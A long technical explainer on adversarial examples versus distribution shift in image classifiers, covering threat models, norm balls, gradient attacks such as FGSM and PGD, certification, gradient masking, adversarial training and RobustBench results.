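# Adversarial examples and distribution shift: worst-case and average-case robustness compared

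## What are adversarial examples, threat models and distribution shifts?

Adversarial examples and distribution shift are two reasons why a machine-learning model that does well in testing can fail in use. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that correctly identifies a panda in one picture but misidentifies it in a second picture that looks the same to a human. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives after training come from a different setting, such as another hospital, camera or year, without anyone having designed the change to cause errors.

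For adversarial examples, researchers measure the worst a model can do on each input when the input is changed within stated limits. For distribution shift, they usually measure the model's average error rate on the new data. Both are called "robustness", but a model with one kind may not have the other. Researchers use both mathematics and experiments to study whether it does, and most of the experiments are on image classifiers.

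### Classifiers, losses and norms

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns a label. For an image, x is a list of numbers that give the brightness of the pixels. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a widely used benchmark, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each given by one number. A deep neural network passes these numbers through many layers of simple operations, computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score.

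A loss function ℓ compares the classifier's output with the correct label y and gives a number that grows as the output gets worse. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Training needs a smoother loss, commonly cross-entropy, which rises as the network assigns the correct label a lower probability.

The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each pair of input and label (x, y). Developers don't have access to P itself, so they minimise the average loss on a finite sample, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains in its review of the field. They then estimate performance on a separate test sample. If that sample also comes from P, a good score is evidence only about performance on P.

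The last ingredient is a norm, which measures the size of a change to an input. Let δ be the list of changes to the individual pixels. The ℓ1 norm of δ is the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line length), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In the 784-pixel digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1, altering every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1 on all three measures. The first change is therefore a tenth the size of the second by ℓ∞, but larger by ℓ1 and ℓ2. A limit on an attacker, such as 0.3, must therefore specify the norm.

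### Three risks and a threat model

Risk, in this literature, is expected loss. The comparison between worst-case and average-case robustness turns on three versions of it.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case risk on P | E_P[ ℓ(h(x), y) ] | Expected loss on data like the training data |
| Average-case risk on Q | E_Q[ ℓ(h(x), y) ] | Expected loss on data from a shifted distribution Q |
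| Adversarial risk | E_P[ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ] | Expected loss when the worst allowed version takes the place of each input |

The perturbation set Δ(x) contains every change δ that an attacker may make to an input x, producing x + δ. Very often it is a norm ball, which contains every change whose norm is at most some budget ε. The set is part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) rightly treats specifying the threat model as the first step towards any guarantee, because the maximum in the table is undefined without a set of allowed changes.

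Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, split the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Knowledge ranges from every parameter of the trained model to little more than its answers to queries. Capability covers which data the attacker can alter, and under what constraints. The formula for adversarial risk assumes an attacker who wants a high loss, alters inputs only after training, and always finds the maximum loss. Real attacks may miss that maximum, so measurements can make a model look more robust than it is, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

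Adversarial risk, though known as a worst-case measure, is an average over inputs of the highest loss that allowed changes to each input can cause. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes it as ordinary risk with an unusual loss function. Similarly, a robust accuracy of 60% means that a model still classifies 60% of test inputs correctly after an attack, but it doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. Uesato and colleagues distinguish adversarial risk from worst-case risk proper, which is the highest loss on any input that the distribution can produce. Computing worst-case risk would mean searching the whole input space, and the computation required may grow exponentially with the number of pixels. They treat adversarial risk as a workable proxy because existing optimisation methods can attempt to search the small neighbourhood around each test input.

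The formula also keeps the original label y for every altered version, which makes sense only if the altered image of a panda still shows a panda. A small enough ε normally ensures this. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) instead makes this condition part of the definition, so a change counts as adversarial only if it changes the model's answer but not the label given by a reference classifier. An input that the model already misclassifies then has no adversarial perturbation. Such an input does add to the risk as defined in the table, because the attacker can normally leave the input unchanged. Robust accuracy in the usual sense can therefore never exceed ordinary accuracy.

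The second and third rows also differ in whether they depend on the classifier. Q is fixed whatever classifier one trains, but the worst δ depends on h, so retraining the model changes its adversarial examples. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) made this point about spam in *Adversarial Classification*, arguing that learning methods that allow for drifting data do not solve the problem because they do not let the drift depend on the classifier.

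### What each average can hide

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely because an image counts as wrong in the worst case if the classifier gets even one allowed version of it wrong. Suppose there are 10 images with 100 altered versions each, and the classifier gets 10 of the 1,000 versions wrong. Its accuracy on versions picked at random is 99%, however the errors are spread across the images. Its accuracy against an attacker who chooses the version of each image depends on that spread. If every image has exactly one misclassified version, the attacker succeeds on every image and worst-case accuracy is 0%. If all 10 misclassified versions belong to the same image, the attacker succeeds only on that image and worst-case accuracy is 90%.

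In one direction there is a guarantee. Let μ(x) be any random rule for choosing changes that stays inside the perturbation set. An average never exceeds a maximum, so for every input

average over δ from μ(x) of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ≤ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h(x + δ), y),

and taking the expectation over P on both sides shows that adversarial risk bounds the average risk of every such rule. Uniform noise in the norm ball is one case. The reverse guarantee is nearly worthless. With 100 equally likely versions, the worst-case error rate is at most 100 times the average one, which in the example allows anything up to 100%. A norm ball in pixel space contains infinitely many versions, and there even this factor disappears.

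The guarantee covers only perturbations in Δ(x). Fog over a street scene can change almost every pixel by far more than ε, so a model with an adversarial risk of zero could still misclassify every foggy picture. The bound also no longer applies if the underlying images change, because the expectation is over P. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on shifts in text, calls a shift "local" if it can be described as a transformation of individual data points, such as adding typing errors, and "global" otherwise. Adversarial risk can bound the loss from a local shift if the transformation always stays within Δ(x), but it gives no bound for a global shift.

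### Kinds of distribution shift

Taken literally, "distribution shift" means any difference between P and Q. The thesis points out that this is too broad to be useful, because in a task with two labels, Q could swap the probabilities that P gives them, and a model that did well on one distribution would do badly on the other. A claim of robustness to shift needs to specify which shifts it covers, much as a claim about attacks needs a threat model.

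The usual classification asks which part of the distribution moves. In covariate shift the inputs change while the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. A translation system trained mostly on news articles and then put to work on social media comments faces something close to this. In label shift the proportions of the labels change, but inputs with a given label look as they did before; an illness becomes more common, say, and its symptoms remain what they were. (There is also concept shift, where P(y | x) itself changes, for instance because new annotators follow other conventions.)

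In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups and only the groups' proportions change. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on a group that makes up 95% of the training distribution and 60% accurate on the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is about 97%. If the groups were equally common, its overall accuracy would drop to 79.5%, although its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

Such differences between groups often come from bias in the training data, a term that covers two separate defects. One is under-representation, where the training set has few examples of some group. The other is spurious correlation, where a property occurs with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives the familiar example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A model can learn the background instead of the animal, and then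 classify a cow on a beach as a camel. In text, according to the thesis, annotators who had to write a sentence contradicting another one frequently used "not" or "never", and models learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the distinction exact. They describe an input as core features c, which carry the label, together with an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

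P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

The middle factor equals 1 when the attribute carries no extra information about the label. A spurious correlation makes this factor well above 1 in the training data but not in the test data, so the attribute unjustifiably raises the model's confidence in a label. Under-representation can occur without such a correlation. It means that some values of the attribute are much rarer than others, and the model is less confident on them. An uneven distribution of labels affects the last factor, P(y).

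Real datasets tend to mix these defects. Yang and colleagues find both spurious correlation and imbalance in Waterbirds, a collection of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They count 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) in the smallest group and 73% in the largest. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the smallest group has 0.3% of the images, and they list imbalance without spurious correlation. If every training example follows the correlated pattern, the correct label is ill defined. For example, if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, "grass against sand" fits the labels as well as "cow against camel". *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) therefore always includes at least one training example from outside the pattern.

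### Two choices that often travel together

Whether to consider synthetic changes or natural data is a separate decision from whether to use the worst-case or average loss, and all four combinations exist.

| | Mean of the losses | Maximum of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic changes | Accuracy under random noise, blur or fog | Robust accuracy in a norm ball |
| Natural data | Accuracy on photographs from new places or cameras | Accuracy on the worst group |

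Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, observe that when researchers turn to more realistic synthetic changes, they often also switch from the maximum to the mean. A gap between a model's score in a norm ball and its score on simulated fog could then come from either the type of change or the switch to the mean. Realistic changes don't have to be paired with the mean, since researchers can also search for the worst fog or lighting within a stated range, as some work on adversarial training does.

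The bottom right cell is a worst case with no attacker. Yang and colleagues define robustness to subpopulation shift as low risk under the least favourable mixture of the groups. This is equivalent to low risk on the worst single group, since a weighted average of group risks is highest when all the weight is on the worst one. In the earlier example, no mixture of the two groups can push accuracy below 60%. Worst-group risk takes the mean within each group and then the maximum over groups, whereas adversarial risk takes the maximum first and then the mean. A model with a good worst-group score can therefore still fail on some individual inputs in every group, while one with a good adversarial score can fail completely on a small group.

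### From spam filters to image classifiers

Biggio and Roli trace the subject to 2004 and call it a misconception that it began in 2014 with deep networks, as many accounts have it. In 2004 Dalvi's group, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers get past linear filters with a few well-chosen words. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the spammer incurs a cost for each feature of a message he changes and gains something if the message gets through. He stops when the cost exceeds the gain, because an email altered past a certain point no longer sells the product. The cost limited how much he would change a message, roughly as the budget ε now limits changes to an input.

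In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. Their attack follows the slope of the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. They tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any.

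Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Biggio's group fixed a distance and looked for the most damaging change within it, whereas Szegedy's group looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

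## How is the worst case inside a threat model found?

Szegedy's group fooled digit classifiers with changes much smaller than the random noise the classifiers could often withstand. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where a short formula gives the worst change in a norm ball. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers search for the worst change and usually can't be sure they have found it.

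### The linear case

A linear classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, adds up the products to get w·x, and adds a constant b. It returns the sign of the resulting score, w·x + b. Changing the image by δ shifts the score by w·δ. If the correct label is +1, the attacker wants this shift to be as negative as possible.

If each pixel may change by at most ε (an ℓ∞ ball), the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time. Pixel i contributes w_i δ_i, which is lowest when the pixel moves by the full ε against the sign of its weight. It then contributes −ε|w_i|. Adding up over all d pixels gives

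min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of w·δ = −ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = −ε‖w‖₁.

When the attacker's change is limited in the ℓ∞ norm, the damage depends on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is the dual norm. For other limits, the damage depends on the corresponding dual. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves the image directly opposite to w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker does best by changing only the pixel whose weight has the largest absolute value, which lowers the score by ε times that value.

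Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72, so the worst case lowers the score by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each number goes up or down by 8/255, the change is just as large in the ℓ∞ norm. Each number still moves the score by about 0.0003, but the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 × √3072, or about 0.017. The worst-case change therefore moves the score √3072, or about 55, times as much as a typical random change.

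If the original score was 0.5, the attacker lowers it to −0.46 and the classifier misclassifies the image. A random change would have to be almost 29 standard deviations from its mean to cause the same error, so no realistic amount of random testing would reveal the problem. The ratio of the attacker's change in score to the standard deviation of a random change also grows with image size. For a 224 × 224 colour image with weights of equal size, it would be about 388, although no single pixel changes by more than before.

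For this classifier, one can compute robust accuracy without attacking anything: it is the share of test images whose score has the correct sign and is more than 0.96 away from zero. (The true share may be slightly higher, since brightness has to stay between 0 and 1 and an attacker cannot darken a pixel that is already black.)

### From one step to many

A deep network isn't linear, but over a small enough distance its loss is nearly so:

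ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ≈ ℓ(h(x), y) + g·δ.

The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes g in a single pass. Since g takes the place of w, the worst change under the approximation is δ = ε sign(g), which moves every pixel up or down by the full budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this attack in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

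FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier. In a neural network, the gradient can change direction as the image changes, so a pixel that should get brighter at first may need to get darker halfway across the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ ball, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start from the original image or from a random point in the ball.
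2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then restart from another random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs ends in a wrong label.

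*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a comparison of attacks and defences, sets α to 0.15ε for most experiments and takes 20 steps when the attacker has full access to the model. With ε = 8/255, a pixel that starts at 0.500 can rise to at most 0.5314. Six upward steps bring it to 0.5282, and a seventh would take it to 0.5329, so the projection puts it back at 0.5314. Twenty steps cover a distance of 3ε. The ball is 2ε wide, so the attack can cross all of it and undo a wrong choice made early on. In an ℓ2 ball, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

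Restarts help because the loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and a single run climbs only one of them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that PGD runs from a very large number of random starting points ended at similar losses. This suggests that more gradient-based searching would gain little, but it doesn't rule out a much higher peak that none of the runs came near.

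### Bounds from both sides

Every change that PGD returns is allowed by the threat model, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum loss. A better attack might still cause errors on images that the model classifies correctly under PGD, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark that ranks defended models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test one model on 50 CIFAR-10 images with increasingly effective attacks. Without an attack, the model classifies 46 of the images (92%) correctly. Accuracy falls to 58% under a simple PGD attack with ε = 8/255, to 54% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and to 52% after a further run with a different loss function. Fifty images are too few to estimate how robust the model is, but because the model stayed the same, the drop from 58% to 52% came from a better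 search.

Certification bounds the loss from above instead. One method applies the dual-norm formula layer by layer. If every pixel stays within ε of its original value, each weighted sum in the first layer changes by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. This gives an interval of possible values for each unit in that layer. Those intervals determine the intervals for the second layer, and so on up to the final scores. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no change in the ball can cause an error.

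The weakness of this method is that it assumes the worst for every unit separately, although a single δ would have to cause all of those extremes at once. The intervals therefore get wider with each layer, and an image that fails the test may be perfectly safe. (Randomised smoothing avoids these intervals by basing its guarantee on how the model labels noisy copies of the input.) Putting the two approaches together gives

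certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, one entry, a five-layer network, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard gives no provable figure for any other entry, so their true robust accuracy could be lower than listed.

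### Defences that hid the gradient

A gradient attack can also fail because the defence has made the gradient useless without removing the errors. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to step in. The developer then reports a robust accuracy as high as the ordinary accuracy. But the levels are 17/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 can push nearly every pixel to a neighbouring level.

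In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. Some defences included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attackers kept this step when running the model but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Other defences transformed the input at random, which made the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. A third group ran a long computation on each input, which made the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large.

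A researcher can notice such a failure without knowing its cause. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If accuracy under attack stays well above chance at that budget, the attack has failed to find the worst case. It is also suspicious if an attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds where one with full access fails, because an attacker with full access could run the output-only attack.

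An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. By 2020 papers commonly included one, but the designers of a defence have little reason to look hard for its weak point. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Adaptive attacks take time and differ from one defence to the next, so they are a poor basis for ranking defences. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are forms of PGD that set the step size automatically. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a network is extremely confident. The other uses a loss that divides by a difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help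 a defence. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and needs no gradient. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence, so Croce and colleagues limit which defences their benchmark accepts. A defence must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. These conditions correspond to the three problems that Athalye's group described. The benchmark also lists the strongest known result from any attack next to the AutoAttack result, and for some models the two differ widely.

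MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal values. Under AutoAttack, the leading network's accuracy seemed to improve from 73.71% to 75.28%. When the evaluators used PGD with BPDA to get past the added operation, accuracy was 73.10%, slightly lower than without the operation. A second network's accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack when the same operation was added, but fell to 68.94% under PGD with BPDA.

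Other entries on RobustBench fell further. The k-Winners-Take-All defence dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one run of PGD. Another, based on differential equations, went from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators reused adversarial examples made for a different network. Which of the two columns people use affects what they conclude from the leaderboard. Bunzel (2026), for example, uses the AutoAttack figures in *VanillaBench* and therefore calls the MeanSparse model the most robust.

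### Training on the worst case

Most of the models that have held up come from adversarial training, which makes the search for the worst change part of training itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* writes it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E_P[ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights of the network. In other words, the developer looks for the weights that minimise adversarial risk.

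In each training step, the developer takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current network, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Each update changes the network's adversarial examples, so the attack has to run again for every batch. With ten steps of PGD, one update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

It isn't obvious that this works, because the worst δ changes when the weights change. Danskin proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient of the loss at the worst δ, with δ held fixed, is also the gradient of the maximum loss. PGD finds the worst δ only approximately, and common networks don't fully meet the conditions, so the theorem gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

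In the linear case, the worst case can be calculated directly. The worst change lowers each image's margin, y(w·x + b), by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every margin. Weights on pixels that carry little information about the label then subtract more from the margin than they add, so training pushes those weights towards zero.

A poor inner search can ruin adversarial training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training on ten-step PGD with training on a cheaper one-step attack, a form of FGSM with added noise, using CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. At the smallest of four perturbation budgets, accuracy under AutoAttack is similar, at 23.78% for PGD training and 22.68% for one-step training. At the largest budget, it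 falls to 4.13% for PGD training and to zero for one-step training. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one attack it trained on but stays vulnerable to attacks with more steps, much like a defence that masks its gradients.

Training on PGD has a milder problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a network with ten-step PGD and tests it against twenty-step PGD throughout training. Robust accuracy on test images jumps at epoch 100 (after a hundred passes through the data), when the developer reduces the size of the weight updates, but then drops significantly as training continues. Stopping near the peak avoids most of this drop.

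### The best current results

RobustBench's main tracks for ℓ∞ attacks are CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. ImageNet's photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes. The table compares ordinary training, an early use of adversarial training and the top entry as of spring 2026.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
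| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Early adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top entry, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Early adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top entry, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The second column gives each network's architecture, and the two numbers for a WideResNet are its depth and width. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained the top CIFAR-10 network on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Attacks still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it normally gets right. On ImageNet, the runner-up is another Swin-L network with 59.56%, six images behind the top entry out of the 5,000 that the benchmark attacks.

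According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 dated from 2024. The ImageNet figures come from the benchmark's list of downloadable models, which leaves out some published work. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an ℓ∞ result 11.4% above the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack, using a large network trained on the DataComp-1B image collection. That network isn't on the list, so 59.68% is probably not the best result achieved.

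### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The ordinary networks in the table are older and smaller than the top entries, so the table may understate how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. It shows a loss of only about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and apparently none on ImageNet. Bunzel compared nearly all of 186 RobustBench models with ordinarily trained models of the same architecture, or of a closely related one where no figure existed for the same architecture.

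| Benchmark and budget | Mean gap in ordinary accuracy | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |

Bunzel found only two cases in which a robust model beat its counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because about half of the matches use a related architecture, and the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections rather than new training runs under equal conditions. Many robust CIFAR models also had extra training images that their counterparts lacked, so the gaps may understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on the same data.

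One explanation for the tradeoff returns to the linear example. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier model in which an input has one feature closely tied to the label y and d features weakly tied to it. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all d has mean ηy and a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so its sign gives the correct label 99% of the time if η = 2.33/√d. With 3,072 weak features, an η of about 0.042 is enough to reach that accuracy.

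An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.084, against the label changes each feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. Accuracy falls from 99% to 1%, although the shift is less than a tenth of each feature's natural variation. A classifier that uses only the strong feature would withstand this attack. But if that feature gives the correct label, say, 95% of the time, the classifier's ordinary accuracy is also 95%, four points lower than before.

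Measurements during ordinary training fit this account. Li and colleagues further trained an image network, which others had trained on 14 million pictures, on Caltech-256, a smaller set of object photographs. At first they tested it every 50 steps, using PGD with a budget of only 1/255. Ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, as one would expect if the network picked up weak features later. The curves don't show which features the network used, so they can't confirm this explanation.

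In the simple model the trade-off is unavoidable, but in practice more data reduces it. Two networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) are on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture. Training on extra images raised ordinary accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. On ImageNet, Bunzel finds that the average robust model trailed the best ordinary model of its time by 25 points in 2019 and by less than 14 in 2024.

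Developers can also choose how to balance ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, sixth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same number of synthetic images as the robust half of MixedNUTS reaches 93.25% and 70.69%, so the combination gains about two points of ordinary accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

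## Why does the threat model decide what counts as an adversarial example?

Each robust accuracy in the last section applies to one perturbation set. For example, MixedNUTS's 69.71% on CIFAR-10 does not show how accurate the model would be if an attacker rotated the image or covered part of it with a sticker. The same altered image can be an adversarial example under one threat model and fall outside the changes another allows.

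### What each part of a threat model changes

An altered input is an adversarial example only if the change is within the attacker's capability and the model's error serves the attacker's goal. If a model labels an altered picture of a cat as "fox", the picture is an adversarial example for an attacker who wants any label except "cat" (an untargeted attack), but not for one who wants the label "dog" (a targeted attack).

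The attacker's knowledge of the model doesn't change which inputs meet the two conditions, but it limits which of them the attacker can find. A white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, can usually find more than a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker moves first and chooses a method that doesn't depend on the model, such as adding the same pattern to every image, the defender can collect some of the altered images and train on them. The problem is then one of distribution shift. Most research on defences assumes that the defender moves first and the attacker adapts to the finished model, although Gilmer and colleagues find that many papers on detecting attacks leave the order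 unclear.

### Two norm balls, neither inside the other

Even two norm balls with ordinary budgets can disagree about which changes are allowed. For any change δ to an input with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) changes every value by the full amount, the change has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

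| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | Inside the ℓ∞ ball of 8/255? | Inside the ℓ2 ball of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes | No |
| 254 values change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| One value changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | No | No |
| A white vertical line on black moves one pixel sideways | 1 | 13.9 | No | No |

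The choice of ball can also reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose the linear classifier from the last section, whose weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, gives an image a score of 0.5. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by 0.96 and cause an error. The ℓ2 attacker can lower it by at most 0.5 × 0.01 × 55.4 = 0.28, so the image has no adversarial example in the ℓ2 ball. Now suppose a second classifier gives the same image the same score but uses only one of the 3,072 values, with a weight of 1.2. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower this score by only 0.04, which is too little to cause an error, but the ℓ2 attacker can lower it by 0.6 and cause one, provided that the value can change enough within its allowed range.

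### Other perturbation sets

The last row of the table shows why researchers also use sets other than norm balls. A viewer would hardly notice that the line had moved, but the change is 28 times the ℓ2 budget. The main sets in use are as follows.

| Perturbation set | What the attacker may do | What it is meant to model |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | Change every value slightly | Changes too faint to see |
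| ℓ2 ball | Make changes of limited total length, spread out or concentrated | Faint changes that may be stronger in places |
| Sparse change (ℓ0) | Change a few values by any amount | Altering a few pixels, or a few words in an email |
| Patch | Change one region by any amount | A sticker on an object |
| Rotation and translation | Turn or shift the whole image | A different camera position |
| Recolouring | Apply one rule for changing colours to the whole image | Different lighting or a colour filter |
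| Perceptual distance | Make any change that a measure of visual similarity rates as small | Whatever people would consider a small change |
| Unrestricted input | Submit anything | An attacker with no original image to stay close to |
| Word substitution | Replace words with others of similar meaning | Rewording a message without changing its sense |
| Working malware | Rewrite a program that must still do its job | Getting a virus past a detector |

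A few numbers can describe a set of rotations, even though the set is far from a norm ball in pixel space. If an attacker tries 31 angles and seven shifts in each of two directions, there are 31 × 7 × 7 = 1,519 versions, few enough to test them all. Other sets of transformations need a gradient search. The usual approach is to write the altered image as A(x, z), where x is the original image, A is a transformation and z holds its settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake in a simulated snowfall. The attacker then runs PGD on z instead of the pixels, keeping z within a norm ball.

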